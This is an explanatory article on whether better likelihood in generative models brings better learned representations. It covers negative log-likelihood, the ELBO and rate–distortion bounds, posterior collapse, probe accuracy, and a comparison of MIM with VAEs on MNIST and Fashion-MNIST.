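# Does better density estimation mean better representations? Likelihood and downstream accuracy in generative models

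## Density estimation, representations, and how each is scored

A generative model is a probability distribution that a computer fits to examples, such as photographs or sentences, and can then use to score or generate new ones. Researchers use these models for two easily confused purposes, density estimation and representation learning. Density estimation means building a model that assigns a probability (for continuous data, a probability density) to every possible data point. In representation learning, researchers want features, a list of numbers for each data point that makes a later task such as classification easier. A single training run often produces both, and many researchers expected progress on one to bring progress on the other.

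Better density estimation does not always mean better representations. In *MIM*, Livne, Swersky and Fleet (2019) trained the same neural networks with two objectives on MNIST, a standard set of small handwritten-digit images. The first was the usual objective of a variational autoencoder (VAE), a model that compresses each image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. The second was their own, the Mutual Information Machine (MIM), which pushes the code to keep more information about the image. On images held back from training, the VAE had the better negative log-likelihood, 80.50 nats against 126.85 for MIM (lower is better). But classifying test digits from the codes alone gave 97% accuracy with the MIM codes and 92% with the VAE codes.

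Livne and colleagues attribute MIM's poor likelihood to its tightly clustered codes, which fit badly with the simple bell-shaped distribution the model assumes for them. With a more flexible distribution, the gap in likelihood shrank from 46 nats to about 3 (82.73 against 79.66), while the accuracies stayed at 97% and 92%.

### What a likelihood measures

*Neural Density Estimation and Likelihood-free Inference* (Papamakarios, 2019) describes the density at a point as how often a process generates data near that point, per unit of volume. This is the probability of landing in a small ball around the point, divided by the ball's volume, in the limit as the ball shrinks. A density must integrate to 1 over the whole space, so a model that raises it in one region must lower it elsewhere.

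The likelihood of a model on a data point is the probability or density that the model gives to that point. Evaluators measure it on held-out data, since a model can score well on its training examples by memorising them. They then take logarithms, average over the $n$ held-out points and flip the sign, which gives the negative log-likelihood (NLL):

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(x_i)$$

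Here $p_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$. The result is in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

For discrete data, the NLL in bits is the average number of bits per data point that a lossless compressor built on the model would need. It is the sum of the entropy of the data, which no model can reduce, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, here between the true distribution and the model. Nobody knows the entropy of handwritten digits, so a single NLL is hard to interpret. Comparing two models on the same data is easier because the entropy is the same for both. The MIM model needs 46 nats, or 67 bits, more per image than the VAE.

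Larger images cost more bits, so papers often divide by the number of dimensions $d$ (one per pixel, or three per colour pixel). Malkin (2026), in *Representation learning and evaluation*, gives the conversion from nats:

$$\text{bits per dimension} = \frac{\mathrm{NLL}}{d\,\ln 2}$$

An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so the VAE's 80.50 nats become 80.50 / (784 × 0.693) ≈ 0.148 bits per dimension. The MIM model's figure is 0.233. Bits-per-dimension figures are comparable only if the data had the same format. Each pixel in this experiment is either black or white, so giving both values equal probability would yield exactly 1 bit per dimension. Malkin puts the best MNIST results at around 1 bit per dimension, but for pixels with 256 grey levels, where equal probabilities would yield 8.

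The per-dimension scale also makes large quantities look small. *Preventing Posterior Collapse with delta-VAEs* (Razavi et al., 2019) reports codes that carry 0.02 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the code carries about 61 bits per image.

Pixel values in photographs are whole numbers, but many models output a continuous density. Such a model can put ever narrower and taller spikes on the whole numbers, making its density there grow without limit, even on test images. The usual fix, explained in *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015), is to add noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 to every pixel. The average log-density on the noisy data can never exceed the average log-probability that a matching discrete model gives to the original data, so the NLL is again a valid, if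 slightly high, count of bits.

### How a variational autoencoder works

A VAE is a latent-variable model. It supposes that each data point $x$ comes from an unobserved code $z$: first draw $z$ from a simple fixed distribution $p(z)$, the prior, then draw $x$ from a distribution $p(x \mid z)$ that depends on the code. The likelihood of $x$ is therefore an average over every possible code, which is far too expensive to compute. A VAE gets round this with a second network that proposes plausible codes for each image. One training step, as Lu (2026) sets it out in a textbook on generative models, runs as follows:

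1. The encoder takes an image $x$ and outputs a mean and a variance for each component of the code. These define a Gaussian distribution $q(z \mid x)$, so the encoder maps the image to a small cloud of codes and not to a single point.
2. The program draws one code $z$ from that cloud.
3. The decoder takes $z$ and outputs a distribution over images, $p(x \mid z)$.
4. The program computes how probable the original image is under the decoder's distribution, and how far the cloud strays from the prior.
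5. It adjusts both networks to raise the first quantity and lower the second.

Together the two quantities form the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big] \;-\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and its negative is called the distortion. The second term penalizes the rate, which is the average number of nats needed to send the code to the decoder. If the rate falls to zero, the encoder produces the same distribution of codes for every image, so the code carries no information about $x$. This failure is known as posterior collapse. The ELBO is a lower bound because the encoder only approximates the true distribution of codes given an image. The gap is the KL divergence between these two distributions, so a VAE's true log-likelihood can be somewhat higher than its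 ELBO.

For black-and-white digits, the decoder outputs the probability that each pixel is white. For continuous data it usually outputs a Gaussian with a mean $\mu$, which is the reconstruction, and a variance $\sigma^2$, which is the spread it predicts around that reconstruction. The cost of one pixel in nats is then

$$\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\ln\sigma^2 + \frac{1}{2}\ln 2\pi$$

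A small variance penalizes errors heavily, while a large one puts density on values that never occur. If the decoder misses a pixel by 0.1, the pixel's negative log-likelihood is 0.92 nats with $\sigma = 1$ and −0.88 nats with $\sigma = 0.1$. It can be negative because a density can exceed 1. The reconstruction and the code are the same in both cases, but the log-likelihood of this one pixel is 1.8 nats higher with the smaller $\sigma$.

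Many designers fix the variance, which reduces the reconstruction term to an ordinary squared error. *Simple and Effective VAE Training with Calibrated Decoders* (2020) compares a decoder that outputs one variance per pixel and colour channel with one that learns a single variance for everything. It argues that learning the variance gives much better performance because the predicted variance then matches the model's actual errors. *Zero-Variance Gradients for Variational Autoencoders* (2025) computes both the mean and the variance from the code, and attributes a significant loss of performance to fixing the variance.

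### Models that reach a likelihood by other routes

An autoregressive model assigns each pixel or word a probability given the ones before it. The product of these probabilities, $p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$, is an exact likelihood. The image models in *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) are autoregressive. A diffusion model learns to undo noise that a fixed process adds to the data in many small steps. Its training objective derives from an ELBO with a term for each step, so the model bounds the likelihood much as a VAE does. Normalising flows transform noise into data through invertible steps and also give an exact likelihood. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train a generator to fool a second network, provide no density.

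### What counts as a representation

In a VAE, the natural choice of representation is the latent code, usually the mean of the encoder's distribution. The code is part of the probability model, and the ELBO includes a penalty on it. An autoregressive model has no such variable, and Tomczak (2021), in *Is the Likelihood-based Deep Generative Modeling appropriate for Representation Learning?*, calls it unclear what a representation is in that case. In practice, researchers use hidden activations from a chosen layer, which are intermediate values that the network computes and that do not appear as a term in the likelihood.

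Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, describe a separate line of research behind each kind of feature. One is rooted in probabilistic models and treats hidden units as random variables to infer, while the other is rooted in neural networks and treats them as steps in a computation. The distinction hardly mattered for the single-layer models of the time, because the same calculation often both inferred the hidden variables and computed the activations. It matters more in deep models, where a result about latent codes need not carry over to activations, even within one network.

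### Scoring a representation

The standard test of a representation uses a frozen encoder, a trained network whose weights are kept fixed. The experimenter runs labelled data through it, trains a simple classifier, called a probe, on the resulting features, and reports the probe accuracy, which is the share of unseen test examples that the probe labels correctly. The probe is linear unless a paper says otherwise. It is deliberately weak because a powerful classifier could work out the labels from raw pixels, and its accuracy would then be a poor measure of the features.

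Scoring representations with a simple linear classifier can take a lot of work. Yan and colleagues froze each Transformer and trained a linear classifier on the activations of each layer to predict the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. They trained for 600 passes through the data at each learning rate in a grid, then kept the best combination of layer and learning rate. The best learning rate differed between Transformers, so a careless search could have changed the ranking of the models.

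A k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) classifier needs no training. It finds the $k$ labelled points closest to a test point in feature space and assigns the majority label. Its accuracy is the share of test points it labels correctly. Livne and colleagues used $k = 5$ and found comparable results with 1, 3 and 10. A linear probe scores well when a flat boundary can separate the classes, while k-NN scores well when members of a class lie near one another. The two can disagree, so some researchers run several classifiers. *Trading Information between Latents in Hierarchical Variational Autoencoders* (2023) applies logistic regression, two kinds of support vector machine and 5-NN to the same codes.

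Razavi and colleagues warn that a highly compressed code may hold the relevant information in a form that a linear probe cannot use. Probe accuracy always depends on the task and the classifier, and features that are excellent for naming objects may be poor for judging their position.

Some accuracies reported for generative models are not probe accuracies. *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (2021) reports both likelihood and accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a close relative of diffusion models, but it measures accuracy with a generative classifier, which picks the class label under which the image is most probable. This tests the density itself, without extracting features.

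### Why FID is not a likelihood

Papers on image generation often report neither of these scores but the Fréchet inception distance (FID). To compute it, an evaluator generates a large set of images, passes them and a set of real images through Inception, a network that other researchers trained beforehand to classify photographs, and fits a Gaussian to each set of features. With means $\mu_1, \mu_2$ and covariances $\Sigma_1, \Sigma_2$, the FID is the distance between the two Gaussians:

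$$\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2\big(\Sigma_1^{1/2}\Sigma_2\Sigma_1^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big)$$

A lower FID is better. Computing FID does not require the probability of a held-out image, so GANs can have an excellent FID and no likelihood. FID uses Inception's features, so it does not test the generative model's own features either. Yan and colleagues replace Inception with a newer network, DINOv2, and distances from the two networks are not on the same scale.

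Theis and colleagues show that a model can produce terrible samples and still have a high likelihood. Their example mixes a good density model with white noise, so that 99% of samples are noise. The mixture still gives every image at least 1% of its original probability, so the log-likelihood falls by at most ln 100, about 4.61 nats. On CIFAR-10 that is 0.002 bits per dimension, while the differences between models can run to thousands of nats. Classification is also largely unaffected, because the good component gives a real image a much higher probability than the noise does and so determines the label almost alone.

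### Why people expected a link

Bengio and colleagues give the classic argument in their review of representation learning. They suppose that a modest number of underlying factors generate the data. A photograph, for instance, results from light sources and the shapes and surface materials of objects. A model that describes the distribution of photographs well should have to capture these factors, and the label is often one of these factors or depends on a few of them. Features that help model $p(x)$ should then help model $p(y \mid x)$, where $y$ is the label.

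Theis and colleagues give a more formal version. When only some images have labels, the most probable parameters of a joint model of images and labels maximise a sum that includes the log-likelihood of the images and that of the labels. With no labels and no prior preference among parameters, only the log-likelihood of the images remains. Early results were consistent with this. The 2012 review reports that jointly training all the layers of a deep Boltzmann machine, an early deep generative model, substantially improved both its likelihood and the classification performance of its features.

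Even so, Bengio and colleagues treated the link as a hypothesis. They asked whether maximising likelihood under a good model was enough or training also needed assumptions about what good features look like, and called the question "clearly open". *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) repeats the argument about shared factors but adds that the factors that explain the data may swamp the ones that also explain the label.

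The ten digit classes carry at most ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats of information, while the VAE uses an average of 80.50 nats per image. Nearly all of those nats describe details such as the slant, thickness and ragged edges of the strokes, and a model can get much better at predicting these without getting any better at telling a 4 from a 9.

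## What a likelihood can and cannot determine about a representation

A latent-variable model is a joint distribution over images $x$ and codes $z$, and any joint distribution splits into two factors:

$$p(x,z) = p(x)\,p(z\mid x)$$

The likelihood depends only on $p(x)$, while the representation is $p(z \mid x)$, the distribution of codes for a given image. Ferenc Huszár, a machine-learning researcher at Cambridge, argued in a 2017 blog post, *Is maximum likelihood useful for representation learning?*, that fitting the data well need not produce a useful code. In his lecture slides, *Probabilistic Representation Learning*, he notes that researchers train a model so that $p(x)$ matches the data but then judge it by how useful $p(z \mid x)$ is.

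Suppose a model matches the distribution of digit images perfectly. Any rule can be used to assign codes to the images, whether the code is the digit's class or a coin toss independent of the image. Averaging the rule over all images gives a prior, and Bayes' rule gives the matching decoder. Drawing a code from that prior and then an image from that decoder reproduces the original distribution of images exactly. The class model and the coin-toss model therefore have the same likelihood on every image, although a classifier could identify the digit only from the class model's code.

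The construction needs a decoder that can take any form the rule requires. *Representation Learning with Latent Variable Models* (2023), a blog post that retells Huszár's argument, therefore limits the argument to an infinite model family, where high likelihood and a useful representation are "two orthogonal directions". Chen, Kingma and colleagues had already written in *Variational Lossy Autoencoder* (2016) that representation learning through generative modelling is ill-posed unless the designer adds further assumptions. They point out that an autoregressive model may match a VAE's log-likelihood without having any latent code.

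### Rate, distortion and the information in a code

Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, made the argument quantitative. They start from the mutual information $I$ between image and code, which is the number of nats of information the code gives about the image. It is zero when the two are independent, and for discrete data it cannot exceed $H$, the entropy of the images. Computing $I$ exactly would require the true distribution of images, which is unknown, but the rate $R$ and the distortion $D$ can be used to bound it from above and below.

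Take the rate first. Let $q(z)$ be the distribution of codes that the encoder produces over the whole dataset, as opposed to the prior $p(z)$. Multiplying and dividing by $q(z)$ inside the logarithm gives

$$R = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{q(z\mid x)}{p(z)}\right] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{q(z\mid x)}{q(z)}\right]}_{I} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The rate $R$ equals the information $I$ in the code plus the KL divergence of the overall distribution of codes from the prior. A KL divergence is never negative, so $R \ge I$.

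For the distortion, suppose the receiver already has the code. On average $H - I$ nats of uncertainty about the image remain, and no decoder can do better than that. A real decoder does worse, by the divergence between $q(x \mid z)$, the true distribution of images behind a given code, and its own output:

$$D = H - I + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z)}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(x\mid z)\,\|\,p(x\mid z)\big)\Big]$$

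Hence $D \ge H - I$, and the two results together give $H - D \le I \le R$. Adding the two equations gives the negative ELBO:

$$D + R = H + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z)}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(x\mid z)\,\|\,p(x\mid z)\big)\Big]$$

The mutual information has opposite signs in the two equations, so it cancels when they are added. This leaves a constant plus penalties for a poorly fitting prior and a poorly fitting decoder.

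Suppose $H$ is 80 nats, which is about right for black-and-white MNIST digits, where the best model that Alemi and colleagues trained reached 80.2 nats. An ideal decoder that ignores its code has $R = 0$ and $D = 80$. A perfect autoencoder, whose code identifies every image exactly, has $D = 0$ and $R = 80$, because its code takes 80 nats to send. Both have a negative ELBO of 80, and so do ideal models at every point in between. A code that stores only the digit class has $R = 2.3$ and $D = 77.7$, and so does a code that stores only stroke thickness in ten equally common grades. A probe could identify nearly every digit from the class code but would do little better than chance with the thickness code.

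Alemi and colleagues urge researchers to report rate and distortion separately instead of a single log-likelihood. This would distinguish a model that ignores its code from a perfect autoencoder, but not a code that stores a digit's class from one that stores its stroke thickness.

Their trained models nearly tie at the low-rate end. In one experiment they varied $\beta$, a weight on the rate in the training objective, for a single architecture with a powerful autoregressive decoder. Setting $\beta = 1$ gives the ordinary ELBO. All figures below are in nats.

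| $\beta$ | Rate | Distortion | Negative ELBO | What the reconstructions keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | 80.6 | Nothing; an 8 came back as a 3 |
| 1.0 | 6.2 | 74.1 | 80.3 | Class and stroke width |
| 0.15 | 120.3 | 8.1 | 128 | Class and individual style |
| 0.1 | 156 | 4.8 | 161 | Nearly every pixel |

The models at $\beta = 1.10$ and $\beta = 1.0$ differ by 0.3 nats in negative ELBO, but the first has an empty code and the second has a code from which the decoder can redraw the right digit. Similarly, 14 models on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from many alphabets, had negative ELBOs between 90.37 and 91.2 nats, but their rates ranged from 0.0074 to 10.92.

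At high rates, models no longer tie on ELBO. An MNIST image holds at most about 80 nats of information, so at a rate of 156, at least 75 nats come from a prior that fits the codes badly. The MIM models of Livne and colleagues had poor likelihood for the same reason. None of the 12 architectures that Alemi and colleagues tried came near the theoretical line at high rates. Ranking their models by ELBO would therefore have favoured those with low rates, including those with empty codes.

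### Why a VAE stops using its code

VAEs with powerful decoders often learn to ignore the code, even though a model that uses it can reach the same likelihood. This is called posterior collapse, and it is commonly attributed to optimisation. Early in training the code carries little information, so the easiest way to lower the loss is to match the encoder's output to the prior, which brings the rate term to zero. Chen and colleagues argue that even a perfect optimiser would usually ignore the code.

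Their argument treats a VAE as a compression method called bits-back coding, in which a sender transmits an image as cheaply as possible:

1. The sender picks a code $z$ from the encoder's distribution $q(z \mid x)$, and lets a second message, which also needs sending, dictate the choice.
2. The sender transmits $z$ at a cost of $-\log p(z)$, then the image at a cost of $-\log p(x \mid z)$.
3. The receiver reconstructs the image, runs the same encoder on it, and works out the second message from the code that the sender picked.

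The second message travels free, so the sender subtracts its length. The expected net cost is exactly the negative ELBO, and it has another form:

$$-\mathrm{ELBO} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[-\log p(x) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The second term is the encoder's error, the gap between its output and the true distribution of codes for that image. When the decoder uses the code, the true distribution is usually too complicated for a simple Gaussian encoder to match exactly. When the decoder ignores the code, the true distribution is just the prior, the same for every image, so the encoder can match it exactly and the error is zero. In the 80-nat example, the loss including the encoder's error might be 81 nats for a decoder that uses the code and 80 for one that ignores it.

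*Representation Learning with Latent Variable Models* derives a related limit for generated images. The information that the code carries about them is at most

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p(z)}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x\mid z)\,\|\,p_{\text{data}}(x)\big)\Big]$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ is the true distribution. If the decoder's output for a typical code is already within half a nat of the whole data distribution, the code can determine no more than half a nat of what the decoder draws.

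Alemi and colleagues tested collapse in a case where they knew the right code. They generated data from a hidden binary variable that took one value 70% of the time, then added noise, so that each observation contained 0.5 nats of information about the variable. Their model was flexible enough to fit the data with or without a code. Training on the ELBO gave a nearly perfect fit and a rate of 0.0002 nats. The code blended both hidden values into one cluster.

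Alemi and colleagues then trained the same model to minimise $D + |\sigma - R|$, with a target rate $\sigma$ of 0.5 nats. It fitted the data just as well, reached a rate of 0.4999, and sorted the codes into two clusters with about 70% and 30% of the probability. For each objective, dozens of random starts gave essentially identical results. The better code depended on knowing the true value of $I$, which nobody knows for photographs. They think a reasonable target is generally not hard to guess. Their simpler remedy is to set $\beta$ below 1, which weakens the penalty on the rate.

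### What a label is worth in nats

Avoiding collapse guarantees only that the code holds something. The digit class is a very small part of what it could hold. Consider a model with a separate density $p(x \mid y)$ for each of ten equally common classes $y$. Its density for an image is the average of the ten, and that average is at least a tenth of the density under the correct class:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{y'} p(x\mid y') \;\ge\; \frac{1}{10}\,p(x\mid y) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad -\log p(x) \le -\log p(x\mid y) + \ln 10$$

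Giving such a model the correct label therefore improves its NLL by at most ln 10, the 2.3 nats that the label carries.

If one model scores 90 nats and another scores 82, the gain of 8 nats is more than three times the most that knowing the label could contribute, and all of it could come from better predictions of ragged stroke edges. In larger images the label's share is smaller still. CIFAR-10 also has ten classes, so its labels contribute at most 2.3 nats, or 0.001 bits per dimension across 3,072 dimensions. ImageNet's 1,000 categories contribute at most ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats, or 0.00005 bits per dimension for a 256 × 256 colour image, which has 196,608 dimensions. Perfect knowledge of the category would therefore change a likelihood reported to two decimals only through rounding.

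This count is an upper bound on how much knowing the label can improve the likelihood, but it doesn't determine what a network learns. A network may need to track a digit's shape to predict where a long stroke will go, and the shape reveals the class. Experiments are needed to find out whether a given network does this.

The same kind of inequality applies to the mixture that Theis and colleagues built from 1% of a good model $p$ and 99% of white noise $q$. About 99 in 100 samples from the mixture are noise, but its log-likelihood on any example is at most 4.61 nats lower than that of $p$, a gap about twice the information in a digit label.

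Classification survives because it starts from an image that the user supplies. If each component has its own label prediction, the prediction of the mixture is $\alpha\,p(y\mid x) + (1-\alpha)\,q(y\mid x)$. Bayes' rule gives the weight:

$$\alpha = \frac{0.01\,p(x)}{0.01\,p(x)+0.99\,q(x)} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ln p(x)-\ln q(x)-\ln 99)}}$$

White noise gives every black-and-white MNIST image a log-probability of −784 ln 2 ≈ −543 nats, while a good model gives a digit about −80, a difference of 463 nats. In a mixture of 99% noise and 1% good model, the noise's larger share reduces this difference by ln 99 ≈ 4.6 nats, to about 459. The noise then has a weight below $10^{-199}$ in the label prediction.

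The trick also works in the other direction. If $q$ reproduces training images with imperceptible noise added, 99% of samples look real, and the log-likelihood again falls by at most 4.61 nats. Sample quality can therefore range from very poor to excellent with little change in likelihood. The classification result covers only labels computed from the densities themselves and doesn't test a probe on learned features.

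### How limited capacity can restore a link

The argument against likelihood is strongest for decoders that can represent anything, which no real decoder can. Huszár's *A Roadmap for Principled Deep Learning* lists as an open question which assumptions make maximum likelihood a good criterion, and one answer is that the decoder is limited.

Many VAEs use a factorised decoder, which predicts each pixel independently given the code, so any dependence between pixels has to pass through the code. Storing the digit class adds 2.3 nats to the rate but improves the predictions for hundreds of pixels at once. The distortion can then fall by much more than 2.3 nats, because without the code, the same missing information adds to the loss at each of those pixels. Putting the class into the code is therefore a good way to raise this model's likelihood.

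The upper limit on the label's value still holds for the mixture of ten class densities. The large saving is measured against a poor baseline, a factorised decoder with no code. Chen and colleagues note that pixels in images are rarely independent of all the others, which is why ordinary VAEs with factorised decoders reconstruct their inputs almost exactly. This is consistent with the MNIST experiments of Alemi and colleagues, in which simple decoders did worse than autoregressive ones at the lowest rates but performed similarly above about 22 nats.

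ELBO training settles where one more nat of rate reduces distortion by exactly one nat. For unlimited models, the best achievable distortion plotted against the rate is a straight line from $(R = 0, D = 80)$ to $(R = 80, D = 0)$, so this condition holds at every point on the line. For a limited architecture the curve bends, and training targets one point on it. Alemi and colleagues found that where this point lies depends sensitively on the architecture and on the relative power of the encoder, decoder and prior. Changing the architecture can therefore change both the information in the code and the likelihood, or change one with little effect on the other.

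Chen and colleagues used this dependence to control what the code stores. Their autoregressive decoder predicts each pixel from only the code and a small window of nearby pixels. Texture is mostly local, so the decoder can model it from the window. An object's overall shape involves pixels that lie far apart, so the decoder can get that information only from the code. The code therefore holds global structure and leaves out texture. They combined this decoder with a flexible, learned prior and reported the best likelihoods at the time on MNIST, Omniglot and Caltech-101 Silhouettes, a set of object outlines.

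The same method can also produce a code that is bad for classification. Chen and colleagues observe that a decoder with access to a heavily down-sampled version of the image would model the overall layout itself and leave fine detail to the code. An object classifier would do better with a code that holds the layout, though a fabric classifier might do better with one that holds fine detail. Likelihood cannot determine which code is better, because that depends on the task.

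A representation may contain the right amount of the right information and still not suit a linear probe. Alemi and colleagues propose mutual information as a better measure of a representation than likelihood. However, *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (2019) points out that mutual information does not change under any invertible transformation of the code, so maximising it as a training objective may give highly entangled features.

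Suppose a two-dimensional code has a standard Gaussian prior, and a straight line separates two classes. Rotating every point about the origin by an angle that grows with its distance from the origin leaves the prior unchanged, because a standard Gaussian has the same density at every point of a circle around the origin. A decoder that first undoes this rotation generates exactly the same images. The likelihood and the mutual information stay the same, but the line between the classes becomes a spiral, and a linear probe does badly on it.

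### Hidden activations are a different case

An autoregressive model has no latent code, so the split of $p(x,z)$ into two factors does not apply to it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that its hidden units may hold meaningful and useful representations. For the last hidden layer, a theorem even supports the opposite conclusion, that the likelihood can constrain the representation.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study models that predict an output $y$, such as the next word or a class label, from an input $x$:

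$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y')\big)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the vector of last-layer activations and $g(y)$ is a learned vector for each possible output. This form covers language models such as GPT-2. Suppose that two of these models, with features $f$ and $f'$, give the same probabilities for every input and output. Suppose also that both satisfy a diversity condition, which roughly requires that $f(x)$ and $g(y)$ use every direction of the feature space. Then $f(x) = A f'(x)$ for some invertible matrix $A$. A linear probe can absorb $A$ into its weights, so it can reach the same accuracy on either set of features. The accuracy of a k-NN classifier may still differ, because $A$ can change which points are neighbours.

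The diversity condition requires more possible outputs than feature dimensions. Language models easily meet this requirement, since GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens. An image model that predicts one of 256 intensities from a thousand features does not meet it.

Two separately trained models never have exactly equal probabilities, and Nielsen and colleagues prove that nearly equal probabilities do not guarantee that the models' features are close to linear transformations of each other. They construct pairs of models whose features fall into clusters, one for each likely output, with the clusters arranged differently in the two models. Lengthening the vectors $g(y)$ makes both models more confident, so the probabilities of the wrong outputs shrink towards zero. In their simulation, the KL divergence between the models fell from 0.8866 to 0.0001 nats, but the mean canonical correlation,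 which is 1 when one set of features is a linear transformation of the other, never rose above 0.001. When a model gives "cat" nearly all the probability for a photograph of a cat, the relative positions of "spaceship" and "chair" have almost no effect on its likelihood, but they do affect the geometry of its features.

Features that differ are not necessarily worse. Both models in the constructed pair still separate the outputs, so a probe for those outputs would succeed on either, but a probe for some other property might not. The same paper has a less artificial example, two classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with two-dimensional features. Their test losses were 1.19 and 1.18. In one, trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in the other between automobiles and horses. The mean canonical correlation between the two sets of features was 0.55. The KL divergence between the two models was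 about 1.1 nats, however, so models with nearly equal losses can differ considerably in their predictions as well as their features.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, look for conditions under which closeness does help. They compare the logits, the scores $f(x)^\top g(y)$ before the model turns them into probabilities, and prove that a small enough distance between logits guarantees nearly linearly related features. A small KL divergence does not by itself guarantee a small logit distance, but it does limit that distance if neither model ever gives an output a probability below some floor $\tau$, with $\tau < 1/3$:

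$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 \le \frac{4(\ln\tau)^2}{\tau}\,d_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

With 50,000 possible outputs, $\tau$ can be at most 1/50,000, and at that value the factor in front of the KL divergence is about 23 million. The bound therefore guarantees a squared logit distance below 1 only if the KL divergence is under about 0.00000004 nats. A similar but weaker bound holds when only one of the two models keeps every output probability at or above $\tau$.

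They also ran an experiment on distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher's predictions. They used synthetic images of birds from 33 classes, each with an annotated attribute such as crest colour. Students trained to minimise the KL divergence classified the birds at least as well as the teacher did, but a linear probe for the 33 attribute values scored only slightly above chance (3%). Students trained to match logits were less accurate on the classes, but the better of the two variants came within 17 percentage points of the teacher on attributes.

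This is good evidence that accuracy on one task can be a poor predictor of probe accuracy on another. It is weaker evidence against likelihood, because on this dataset the logit-matching students had both better features and a smaller KL divergence from the teacher.

Network size also matters. In the 2025 paper, Nielsen and colleagues trained up to 20 networks at each of several widths on a simple two-dimensional classification problem. Wider networks had more similar output distributions and more similar features, so capacity may reduce the variation in representations that the theory permits. However, features that are similar across retrained networks are not necessarily useful. The theorems also cover only the last layer, while probes often read earlier layers, as in the layer-by-layer search of Yan and colleagues. Identifiability for those layers remains an open problem.

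## Controlled comparisons of variational autoencoders

In theory a model can have a good likelihood and a useless code, but we need experiments to find out how often trained networks do. The most informative experiments keep the data and most of the network fixed, change one thing, and measure both likelihood and downstream accuracy. Several groups ran such comparisons on VAEs between 2018 and 2020, mostly on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey-scale pictures of clothing in ten classes. The networks are small by current standards, and their best probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 68%, so the differences between models matter more than the absolute scores.

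### The same networks with two objectives

Livne and colleagues gave their MIM models and VAEs the same encoder, decoder, prior and code length (80 numbers), so the models differed only in their training objective.

An encoder and a decoder give two ways of producing an image together with a code. One can take a real image and encode it, or draw a code from the prior and decode it. The two procedures have joint distributions $q(z \mid x)P(x)$ and $p(x \mid z)p(z)$, where $P(x)$ is the true distribution of images, and in a perfect model these coincide. Livne, Swersky and Fleet (2019), in *High Mutual Information in Representation Learning with Symmetric Variational Inference*, a short paper on the same method, write the VAE loss, up to a constant, as the KL divergence from the encoding distribution to the decoding one. MIM replaces that loss with

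$$D_{\mathrm{JS}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(H_q(x,z) + H_p(x,z)\big)$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of the gap between the two joint distributions, and $H_q$ and $H_p$ are their entropies. The entropy of an image and its code together is

$$H(x,z) = H(x) + H(z) - I(x;z)$$

Lowering it therefore raises the mutual information $I$, lowers the entropy of the images or codes themselves, or does both. Codes with low entropy bunch into tight clusters. Nobody can compute the full objective, because it involves the unknown distribution of images, so the program minimises an upper bound on it:

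1. It encodes a batch of real images, which gives half of the image–code pairs.
2. It draws codes from the prior and decodes them into generated images, which gives the other half.
3. It computes the log-probability of every pair under the encoder's joint distribution and under the decoder's, and adjusts both networks to raise the average.

The encoder's joint distribution needs a density for the image, and MIM takes it from the decoder, so the method adds no parameters. However, MIM needs two to five times as many training passes through the data as a VAE.

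Step 2 is too slow for an autoregressive decoder, which generates one pixel at a time, so Livne and colleagues trained such models with a variant, A-MIM, that uses only encoded real images. Its loss is close to that of a VAE. The main difference is that the VAE loss subtracts the joint entropy $H_q(x,z)$, which favours spread-out codes that carry little information about the image.

They tested two architectures, the convHVAE, which is convolutional, and the PixelHVAE, which has an autoregressive decoder. They trained each with a standard Gaussian prior and with a VampPrior. The VampPrior is a mixture of the distributions that the encoder outputs for a set of learned artificial images, so it can fit clusters in the codes. The accuracies below are for a 5-NN classifier on the codes, and the PixelHVAE rows use A-MIM.

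| Data | Architecture and prior | NLL, MIM (nats) | NLL, VAE (nats) | Accuracy, MIM | Accuracy, VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | convHVAE, standard | 126.85 | 80.50 | 97% | 92% |
| MNIST | convHVAE, VampPrior | 82.73 | 79.66 | 97% | 92% |
| MNIST | PixelHVAE, standard | 114.96 | 79.04 | 95% | 86% |
| MNIST | PixelHVAE, VampPrior | 79.04 | 78.60 | 96% | 81% |
| Fashion-MNIST | convHVAE, standard | 272.14 | 225.40 | 83% | 76% |
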